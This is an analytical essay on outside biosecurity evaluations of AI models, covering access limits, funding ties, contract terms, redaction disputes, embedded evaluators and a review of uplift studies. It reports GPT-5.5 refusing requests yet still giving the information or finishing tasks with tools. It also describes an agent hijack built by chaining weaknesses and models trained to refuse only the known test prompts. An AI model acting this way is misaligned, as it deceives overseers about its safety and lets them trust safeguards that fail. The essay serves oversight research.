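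Four days is slightly short even by the field's standards. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from April 2 to April 9. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

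More money can make up for some of the lost time. The earlier budget for a one-week test allowed 142 hours for running benchmarks, reading transcripts and talking to the model. One person would need about 18 working days for this, and five people could do it in four. They could also leave some of the reading until after their access ended. But money can't do much to speed up steps that have to happen in order. If a model refuses half of a task, someone has to notice, work out why, rewrite the task and run it again.

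Evaluators can miss ways to attack a product if they stop early. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a security test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. CAISI found two weaknesses and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack and could take control of the computer session about half the time. If CAISI had run out of time before that analysis, it might have reported that the product's defences had held.

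Developers can reasonably object to long tests. Twenty business days is four weeks, or about 40% of the time between Sol and Astra, and the model may change so much in that time that the results no longer apply to the version the public gets. A sensible compromise would be to give evaluators an early checkpoint for most of the 20 days and the final version for the last few, so they could repeat the tests with the most important results. This seems practical, since SecureBio had several checkpoints of Sol during its test.

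### Dependence on access

The short Astra test raises the question of how much outside funding would have helped. The argument that it would not have made SecureBio independent goes like this:

1. Some questions about biological misuse require an unreleased model or one without safeguards.
2. Only the developer can supply such a model.
3. The developer can say no, or can limit the version, the time and the topics.
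4. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason not to annoy the developer.
5. Money from someone else doesn't change any of this.

If all five are true, an evaluator can refuse every payment from a developer and still depend on it.

Testers clearly need special access to measure what a closed model can do before its launch. They need it much less to measure how well the public version refuses dangerous requests, and not at all for open-weight models. Developers' control over who gets special access is hard to dispute.

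The developer's freedom to say no comes mostly from law and bargaining power. NPR reports that no law requires outside evaluations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. The shortage of biosecurity experts gives SecureBio little leverage, because a developer that can launch without any outside test doesn't need to compete for a scarce evaluator. A developer agrees mainly because it wants the credibility or has promised to have its models tested. OpenAI, for example, has committed to independent assessments under a voluntary agreement with the White House.

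Evaluators have a reason to be agreeable, but that isn't evidence that developers punish critics. If anything, SecureBio's experience suggests they don't. After it publicly criticised GPT-5.5's refusals, OpenAI gave it a helpful-only version of the next model. It got less time with Astra, but a crowded launch schedule could explain that just as well as resentment. One evaluator's experience isn't much evidence, though, and an evaluator that had lost its access might keep quiet in the hope of getting it back.

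Outside money does give an evaluator some protection, so the claim that it changes nothing is the weakest part of the argument. An evaluator with its own budget can write its questions months in advance, turn down a test that is too short to be useful, and complain about the terms without putting its salaries at risk. This protection is limited, though, since donors may support an evaluator largely for its access to unreleased models. If a developer stopped cooperating, the evaluator could lose those donors as well as its access.

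METR is a good test of the argument because it takes no money from AI companies. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In October METR published a proposal for assessing unreleased models, which said that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its first four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and the research nonprofit Transluce. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

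The assessors will see far more than most outside testers do. OpenAI lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things it may share, depending on the assessment. But they can't read the company's internal messages, an AI safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

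METR's financial independence evidently didn't get it the access it wanted. That independence may have made it easier to publish an ambitious proposal beforehand, which lets readers see how much less access METR received than it asked for. Biosecurity evaluators could likewise publish a standard list of the model versions, information and time they ask for, so that readers could compare it with the access granted for each test.

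*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. None of the four assessments is mainly about biology, so an evaluator of biological misuse will probably have to negotiate its own terms for now.

Governments seem to get more access than most private evaluators do. OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and AISI as voluntary, and they have covered joint testing of its safeguards against biological misuse. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and of known weaknesses. One likely reason for this greater access is that a government can pass laws, so refusing it carries a risk that refusing a nonprofit doesn't. But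 a voluntary agreement still leaves the final decision about access to the company, as AISI found when it couldn't check OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5.

A university researcher who uses only public and open-weight models can criticize developers freely, because the university pays her salary, she has signed no agreement with a developer and she has no special access to lose. But she can't say much about models that haven't been released. If she accepts a helpful-only version from a developer, she will learn more and will also have a reason to soften her criticism, like other testers with special access. She will still find it easier to give up that access than someone whose income depends on the next test.

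The argument therefore seems right for tests before a launch, although some evaluators are much more dependent than others. An evaluator that would lose its most interesting work by declining a developer's offer is in a much better position than one that would also have to lay off its staff. Donors who want to free an evaluator from developers' fees should ask what it would do if a developer offered only four days for testing. Ideally, it would have other useful work ready and could afford to decline.

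### Testing without an agreement

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can do the most with open-weight models. They can remove the refusals, fine-tune the model, study its internal calculations and take as long as they like, which amounts to most of the third level of access. Charnock and colleagues note that the deepest methods have proved most useful on these models. Other researchers can also repeat the work, because the developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

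Such a test reveals less about the best closed models the further behind the open-weight ones are. On SecureBio's main virology test, the best OpenAI score rose from 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to 57.8% for Astra five months later. Suppose, for illustration, that the best open-weight model was exactly five months behind. It would have scored 52% when Astra came out, and a researcher who tested it would have correctly concluded that the best models beat every expert who took the test.

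The same researcher would have missed Astra's success at designing proteins, because no model SecureBio had tested five months earlier could do that within the task's limits. A lag of a few months may barely change an average score, but it can completely hide a new ability. The real lag changes with each release and may differ between biology and programming, so general rankings of models are a poor guide to it. A funder should ask for scores from the latest open-weight and closed models on the same biology tests. SecureBio already compares both kinds.

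Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake. If one is six months behind the best closed model but anyone can remove its refusals, it may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that refuses to help.

Researchers can close some of the remaining gap by fine-tuning an open-weight model on biology. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a skilled group could build for itself, but it is a less convincing stand-in for a closed model because the result depends on the researchers' data and skill. A low score may only mean that the training went badly. If the training goes well, the researchers have made a more dangerous model and need to keep it secure, which adds to the cost and may be too much for a small university group.

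Waiting for a closed model's release is cheaper and works well for testing safeguards. SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards this way because OpenAI had turned off the outer filters for the earlier test. The results come too late to affect the launch, but they can still lead the developer to fix a weakness. Researchers should save their transcripts and record the exact model version, because nobody can repeat the test if the developer updates or withdraws the model.

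An access programme can shorten the wait. Sol, for example, went first to a limited set of trusted organisations, and a university among them could have started testing before the public release. But early access may not include a helpful-only version, and the company still chooses who gets in. Programmes with published entry rules and a fixed period of access would give the company less discretion, so a university could publish an unwelcome result without fear of losing access soon afterwards.

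Legal duties could go further because they would limit the developer's freedom to refuse access. The nearest thing at present is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to the companies that sign it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and says that for monitoring after release, companies should give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. They add that the code leaves room for disagreement about what counts as appropriate access, so an evaluator and a company could still be arguing about which version to test as the launch date approaches.

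## Terms that protect the evaluator's judgement

Evaluators and developers can avoid some last-minute arguments by agreeing on terms before the test. A contract can limit how much the developer's control of the money, the model and the timetable affects the findings, though it can't force the developer to offer access. The nearest thing to a standard set of terms is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. It consists of a standard and a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, one of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, founded and chairs the forum.

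SecureBio groups AEF-1's conditions under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the conditions that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist has more specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Because AEF-1 is voluntary, it binds a developer only if the contract includes it.

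Developers describe outside assessment quite differently. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that such assessments can complement a company's internal work but don't replace it. It says developers bring in assessors when they expect the most useful results, give them only the minimum information necessary and expect them to keep confidentiality agreements. It lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment but offers no terms on publication, conflicts of interest or payment. It would even let a company's own staff do open-ended assessments if they were separate enough from the teams whose work they were checking. However, the Forum was describing its members' practices, not proposing a standard, and it named funding and the sharing of findings as unsolved problems.

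### Terms to settle before the test

The developer and the evaluator should first agree on the question the evaluation will answer. Outsiders hired to confirm a developer's own results work within its framework, and those hired for extra expertise may only design tests for its internal use. A developer could commission either kind of work and later tell the public that independent experts had evaluated the model. To prevent this, the contract should state the question in a sentence or two and give the evaluator the final decision on methods, as SecureBio's principles do. The clause has failed if the developer's public claim is broader than the question. This would happen if, for example, the developer said an evaluator had found the model safe when the evaluator had only checked whether some laboratory questions were well designed.

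Evaluators also need to keep control of the test questions, since a developer could otherwise train a model to refuse exactly those prompts. SecureBio keeps some tasks private, reports only summary scores and forbids firms to train on its tests. It compares results on the private tasks with those on the rest. If a model refused 95% of the shared dangerous prompts but only 70% of similar private ones, the 95% figure would overstate how well its safeguards work.

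SecureBio and Apollo Research both refuse payment that depends on the result. There seems to be no public case of a developer offering a bonus for a reassuring report. A more likely problem is an ordinary commercial clause, such as one that makes the last instalment due when the client "accepts" the report. If half of a $51,000 fee depended on acceptance, the developer could hold back $25,500 until it liked the wording. It is safer to pay everything in advance or on fixed dates, with a set fee if the developer cancels halfway. It is a bad sign if an invoice is unpaid while the two sides are still discussing a draft.

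Apollo Research has a rule against taking investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation, and it turns down work that would misrepresent its research. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. This makes the investment rule more important, because a for-profit company can sell shares in itself.

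The contract should name the model versions and the number of days of access, because a promise of "adequate access" is hard to enforce. SecureBio asks for a version close to the planned release and another without filters or safety training. But the Frontier Model Forum thinks a representative version and the existing documents may be enough for an open-ended assessment.

Developers sometimes give evaluators less than they agreed to, as OpenAI did with Astra. A good contract therefore gives the evaluator a remedy, such as the right to drop some tests, call the report preliminary and publish the reason. SecureBio already promises to state in its public report when it considers its access insufficient. Readers should be suspicious of a developer's summary that gives scores without the days of testing and the model versions tested.

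Evaluators can also register their analysis by depositing a dated plan before they see any results. This prevents them from choosing the most convenient analysis afterwards, and SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 shows how much that choice can matter. Neither SecureBio's principles nor Apollo's norms mention registration.

One of the agent tasks was to plan a protein-design project, and GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every run. Counting each refusal as a zero would have made the model look perfectly safe, while leaving out the refused runs would have left no data. SecureBio also scored what the model wrote after refusing, and the model earned marks for it. On a different set of tasks, SecureBio's published scores counted refusals as zero, and readers learn only from the text that the refused answers to one task were usually partly correct.

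If a plan for a biological test is too sensitive to publish, the evaluator can give it to a trusted outsider or publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan. If the final report omits a planned measure without explanation, something has probably gone wrong. Evaluators should still report unexpected findings, as long as they label them as unplanned. For example, SecureBio may not have planned to look for answers inside refusals.

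### Terms for the report

SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. This review can also catch mistakes, such as a wrong setting. But it lets the developer argue for milder wording or delay the report until after the launch. A contract can reduce these risks by setting a deadline of, say, five working days, requiring comments in writing and leaving every decision on wording to the evaluator. A developer that still disagrees can publish a reply. The warning signs are a report that appears weeks after the launch and conclusions that soften between drafts without any new data. Outsiders can see that a report is late but not that its conclusions have softened, so the evaluator should keep its drafts and the comments on them for a funder or panel to inspect.

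A right to redact gives a developer more power than a right to comment. The best recent example is METR's November 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, though it did not concern biology. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to a German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the study's findings depended on the redacted material.

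METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts included METR's analysis of what might slow progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

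The redactions evidently didn't hide the main finding, since METR reported, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market launch, that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But readers had to take METR's word for much of it. METR's right to say that something was missing, and how much it mattered, is worth copying, because otherwise readers can't tell a weak argument from a strong one whose evidence has been removed.

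A publication clause is meant to stop unwelcome reports from being withheld. SecureBio publishes its own report or a shorter "assessment statement" alongside the developer's, but only where it considers disclosure appropriate. Apollo gives every new project its highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to share more must justify it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* starts from the opposite default, maximum transparency. UK AISI notes that the Canadian institute makes an exception for sensitive chemical and biological details.

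For biological tests, it makes sense to keep methods private and publish conclusions by default. Even when an evaluator can't publish results, it should be able to announce that a test took place, when it happened, which model versions were tested and who paid for it. If a developer mentions an outside test and the evaluator has published nothing about it, readers have reason to ask why.

### Disclosing ties and correcting mistakes

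AEF-1's checklist has a question about current employment but apparently none about recent employment or job offers. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's Anthropic study was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR's checklist correctly recorded that nobody was working for both organisations. To its credit, METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself. Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI when he worked on a study of several companies, including OpenAI, and according to Bak-Coleman the checklist didn't mention that either.

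Many scientific journals have stricter rules. *PNAS*, for instance, considers interests from the previous 48 months relevant. Under that rule, SecureBio would have had to disclose any work for OpenAI since April 2022 when reporting its April 2026 test of GPT-5.5.

AEF-1 also treats a developer's competitors less strictly than the developer itself. An evaluator must disclose any shares a competitor holds in it, but the condition about control covers only the company whose model the evaluator is testing. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If it did, the condition would not apply, even though Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

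The most extreme example in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is an invented evaluator who has given his shares to his sister, is considering a job offer from the company he is testing, and runs an evaluation organisation funded by the charity of one of that company's investors. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. This is a good argument for adding questions, but the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should still cover at least the job offer. More questions also can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited to test the next model. Bak-Coleman also objects that many of the forum's members share funders and former colleagues, so a second opinion from another member may be less independent than it looks.

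In a small field, excluding everyone with a past tie could leave nobody to run the test. Two American heart associations, whose rules Bak-Coleman cites, let an expert with a tie to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. A similar compromise would let a virologist who used to advise OpenAI help write questions while someone else graded the answers and wrote the conclusions.

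Funders could also require evaluators to fill in the template from *Audit Cards* (2025), which covers how the developer selected and paid the evaluator, and how much time, money and computing power the evaluator had. The disclosure clause has failed if outsiders first learn of a tie from a journalist or a LinkedIn page.

Mistakes in an evaluation may come to light only after everyone has been paid. SecureBio promises to publish corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind. The developer's safety report also needs correcting, because many readers will see only that. A contract could require the developer to update its report with a link to any correction within a week.

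### Who decides what is too dangerous to publish

Secrecy is easier to justify in biology than in most kinds of testing. A full transcript could contain instructions useful to an attacker, and even a list of the questions a model answered well could show someone where to look for help. But readers can't easily check a claim that something is dangerous without seeing the material. A developer could use such a claim to hide that its safeguards had failed, and an evaluator could use it to hide a badly designed test.

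SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information, but gives them "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio itself withholds dangerous material, which it identifies by comparing it with a set of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

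An existing list of dangerous topics is useful because it was written before anyone knew the test result. But SecureBio wrote the list itself and also chooses whether to consult outsiders. The rule on developers has a larger gap. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so a developer could claim that a poor refusal rate was business information. The contract should therefore list what counts as confidential, such as the model's design and training data, and state that scores, refusal rates, model versions and testing dates do not.

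The GPT-5.5 report shows that evaluators can often publish a finding without its dangerous details. SecureBio quotes a reply in which the model declines to recommend a tool for a dangerous purpose and then names suitable tools anyway. Square brackets replace the purpose and the tools' names. Readers can see that the refusal failed without learning anything useful to an attacker.

The people who could do this review have different strengths and different reasons to get it wrong:

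| Reviewer | What it knows best | Reason to hide too much | Reason to publish too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its safeguards | A bad result could delay a launch or hurt sales | Details of a strong safeguard make good publicity |
| Evaluator | The test and what the answers mean | Secrecy hides its mistakes and keeps its questions reusable | A striking example attracts attention and donors |
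| Funder | Why it commissioned the test | A dull or awkward result may embarrass it | An alarming result may support its cause |
| Outside panel | How the material compares with what is already public | People will blame it for a leak but rarely for silence | It has little reason to |

The developer should have the least say over hazards, although its advice is useful when a weakness can still be exploited. Funders don't obviously need a vote, since they can require a review and pay for it without taking part. The evaluator is usually the best first reviewer because it understands the material, and an outside panel should decide the difficult cases.

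One weakness of a panel is that its members lose nothing by being too cautious. One remedy is to give them the text with the scores and the model's name removed, so that they can judge whether a passage would help an attacker without knowing whether the result favoured the developer. This wouldn't work when the score itself is hazardous, for example when it identifies the public model that is most helpful with a particular dangerous task. The panel could then delay publishing the figure until the developer had fixed the problem, and set a date to reconsider it.

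The panel could also read the complete report and publish a short statement on whether the public version is a fair summary. That would have helped readers of METR's Anthropic study, who had no second opinion on the evidence they couldn't see. If three specialists each spent eight hours on the review at $150 an hour, it would add $3,600, or about 7% of the estimated price of a one-week test.

Some groups avoid most of the problem by leaving out dangerous material. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on biological evaluations that uses only lawfully public information and general discussion. The group also checks its documents against its information-handling rules before circulating them. This suits its aim of making evaluation results easier to compare, but nobody could test an unreleased model that way.

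### What the GPT-5.5 report is evidence of

OpenAI paid for the test, and the OpenAI Foundation was still deciding on a grant to SecureBio when SecureBio published the report. SecureBio therefore had a possible financial motive to withhold unfavourable findings, but it reported that some of GPT-5.5's refusals went on to give the requested information. It found this in both sets of agent tasks and in the experts' conversations. In some runs, the model refused but kept using its software tools and finished part or all of the task.

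This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't have a veto, or at least didn't use one. Suppose an evaluator under no pressure would publish such a finding 90% of the time, and one whose client could veto bad news would publish it 5% of the time. Publication then multiplies the odds that there was no veto by 18. But an evaluator with only a slight tendency to please its client might still publish the finding 75% of the time. Publication multiplies the odds against that kind of bias by only 1.2, so it is very weak evidence that the evaluator was unbiased.

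The report's opening summary is milder than some of its findings. It calls the refusals "relatively robust" and mentions that rewording a request could weaken them, but the fact that refusals sometimes contained partial answers appears only further down. There is a reasonable explanation for this, because the models usually steered the experts away from practical details, and SecureBio thought this probably limited the help available to beginners. Still, someone who read only the summary would miss the finding that best shows SecureBio's independence.

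The criticism may also have done OpenAI little harm, since it launched the model anyway and left the finding out of its own summary. A result serious enough to stop a launch would be a harder test of the relationship, as would an evaluation whose results SecureBio decided not to publish.

The GPT-5.5 report is weaker on disclosure. SecureBio promises in its principles to include a funding statement in every public report, but none of this report's three main sections mentions who paid. The published principles refer to the later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the promise may be newer than the report. Evaluators should state who paid in one line next to the summary, even if they also disclose it elsewhere, because few readers will look for it in an appendix.

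### Evaluators inside the company

These terms matter even more for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and may see its internal data as well as its models. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter calls for embedded evaluators to have full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

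Accenture's work at Anthropic doesn't appear to meet the last of these conditions, because the firm also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one evaluation contract, unlike some small nonprofits, but a damaging report on Claude could make Accenture's own services harder to sell. Using separate teams for evaluation and promotion would help a little, but no clause in the evaluation contract can remove the other business. Anthropic would therefore need a different firm for any judgement that could seriously affect sales. Accenture could still do more routine work, such as checking whether staff had followed a written procedure.

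The letter's signatories also wanted each developer to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. This is useful in biology because two competent experts can draw different conclusions from the same answer. A developer would also find it harder to rely on the mildest evaluator, as long as each one can publish separately.

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. An employee might mention that an earlier version of the model scored higher, or that the company ran a biological test and never wrote it up. In October 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees, who OpenAI said had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

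Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. He feared this would lead the company to cut corners on safety. OpenAI disputed the two men's characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors, was completing contracts with them and still regarded working closely with independent safety organisations as a core part of its approach to safety.

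Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who tells an evaluator something without permission may break the company's information policy and also give the evaluator what it needs. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what information the employees handled, who received it and what the policy allowed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

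A contract could list what employees may never share, such as the model's parameters or customers' data, and allow them to discuss everything else with the evaluators without asking first. It could also forbid the company from punishing anyone for a conversation within those limits and name someone outside the employee's chain of command to settle disputes. Silence from employees would still be hard to interpret, since they might be afraid or have nothing to report. Evaluators could at least publish how many interviews they asked for, how many took place and whether a manager was in the room.

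## Judging the biological studies done so far

Readers of a biological study rarely see the contract behind it, so they have to judge the work from the published report. That report may not make clear who paid, who supplied the model or who could have stopped publication. Six studies, or sets of studies, show how much a careful reader can learn from the published reports.

Two of these studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which biologists and students answered questions about making a biological threat, and half of the participants had help from GPT-4. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, report a 2023 exercise at RAND in which teams planned an attack on paper.

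Anthropic's own trials also asked for written plans. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a practical task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the American government funds. The two largest recent studies are the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues and the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues. Most of Zhang's team worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

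| Study | Who paid, and the funder's role | Models, and who supplied them | Registered in advance? | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, which also designed the trial and wrote the report | GPT-4 from OpenAI, without refusals for the biologists | No registration mentioned | 50 biologists and 50 students | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
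| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Payer unclear; RAND designed it with a contractor | Two unnamed models from summer 2023; AI companies arranged access | Design published in 2023, before the final results | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | Plans 0.22 points worse out of 9 with a model (about −1.2 to +0.8) |
| Anthropic's trials | Anthropic, which also designed them and published the results | Claude, with safeguards removed for the planning trials | None apparent | Small groups; eight people in the laboratory pilot | Much better plans with the newest models; no uplift in the 2024 laboratory pilot |
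| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Los Alamos, from its own research funds | ChatGPT with the o1 model, from OpenAI | No registration mentioned | 10 novices | 4 of 5 finished with AI and 3 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation; consulted on design, and two had seats on the advisory board | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off | Yes | 153 novices | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without; later estimate of 1.4 times (0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task |
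| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Apparently Scale AI and SecureBio, whose staff ran it | Mid-2025 models from several developers, through Scale AI's platform | None apparent | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (2.63 to 6.87) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The one for the RAND exercise is a rough calculation from the published scores.

### The 2024 studies

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". That wording depended partly on how many things it chose to measure. It scored five outcomes on each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes 50 comparisons. With that many, a few will look significant by luck, so OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If it corrected for all 50, a result had to be less than 0.1% likely to arise by chance, and no result met that threshold.

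In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The same data could therefore have supported the headline "GPT-4 significantly improves accuracy". Correcting for multiple comparisons was legitimate, and a company trying to hide the effect probably wouldn't have printed the footnote. But without a registered plan, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose its 50 comparisons before or after it saw the results. OpenAI also warned that this kind of correction protects against false alarms, while missing a danger may be much worse.

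The trial also gave the biologists in the AI group a version of GPT-4 without refusals, while the students had the ordinary version. The biologists gained more, but this could be because they asked better questions or because their model didn't refuse to answer. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

At RAND, Mouton and colleagues gave each three-person team seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Four teams had only the internet and eight also had a model. Eight experts scored the teams' plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The average scores were 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one, a difference that luck could easily explain (p = 0.64).

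Mouton and colleagues concluded that models at the time could not help plan such an attack. Twelve teams are too few to establish this, since the interval allows for an improvement of almost a point. The low scores are better evidence, because no team came close to a workable plan. But the internet-only group was an unreliable comparison, because one of its four teams used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario and got the lowest score of the four.

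A team's make-up seems to have mattered more than its access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to AI. Two teams whose members knew little about biology or AI ranked last and third from last out of 15. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, ranked first. But it had relied mostly on the scientific literature, and its plan did not go through the formal scoring session, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

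These two studies, one by a company and one by a research institute, shared a contractor, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon wrote OpenAI's tasks and graded the answers. It also helped design the RAND exercise and supplied 18 of its 45 participants, so a blind spot at Gryphon could have affected both studies. If anything, OpenAI's study found more sign of uplift than RAND's. OpenAI suggested that this was partly because the biologists in its study had a model that didn't refuse.

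### Anthropic's trials and the Los Alamos pilot

Anthropic paid for its own trials, supplied the model and decided what to publish, so it had about as much control as a payer can have. Yet its planning trials found substantial uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, that finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4. A company is less likely to invent a result that makes its product more expensive to run and less convenient to use.

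The size of the effect is harder to trust than its direction. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier uplift studies could have as few as eight to ten participants, and in groups that small one talented person can change the average a lot.

The Los Alamos pilot is the only one of the six with a clearly public payer. Romero-Severson and colleagues used the laboratory's research funds, and OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT. Ten volunteers, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, tried a standard three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed the right product for three people with AI and two without.

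If AI had made no difference, a lead of three to one or better would still have appeared about 26% of the time, and a lead of four to three about half the time. The results are "consistent with" uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but they are just as consistent with no uplift. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt, so the totals don't show what people could have done without that help.

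Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers running studies like theirs should focus less on statistical tests and more on describing what people do. Their observations partly support this. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A developer or safety team could use this finding, which a completion rate would not have revealed.

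But researchers have more freedom when they describe results than when they count them, and a payer's influence is hardest to detect where researchers have the most freedom. An unsympathetic reader could always suspect that the researchers chose the anecdotes to suit OpenAI. Researchers can avoid this problem by registering the main outcome in advance and then describing everything else as fully as they like.

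Although publicly funded, the pilot still had some connection to OpenAI. Romero-Severson and colleagues thank two OpenAI employees for technical help, one of whom was the first-named author of OpenAI's 2024 trial. The pilot was also slow. Los Alamos researchers had begun testing GPT-4o on laboratory tasks in July 2024, according to Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, but the pilot came out in December 2025, after newer models had overtaken o1.

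### Why the two 2026 results differ

Hong and colleagues found that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished that this comparison is weak evidence either way. After seeing the data, the team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes a modest hindrance and a large benefit, though the team put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

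Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies' intervals fall 0.01 short of overlapping, which makes their results look contradictory.

Part of the gap arises because the two studies used different measures. Zhang and colleagues describe their interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group. Hong and colleagues compared the chances of success directly. Accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' study rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. Expressed as a direct comparison of chances, their interval would run from about 2.4 to 5.3 and overlap slightly with Hong and colleagues' interval. A real difference probably remains, but it is smaller than the headlines suggest.

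A cynic could attribute the remaining difference between the results to funding. The industry's forum helped pay for the trial with the reassuring result, while an organisation that exists to reduce biological risk co-wrote the study with the alarming one. Differences in participants or models don't easily explain the gap, since both studies used novices and much the same generation of models.

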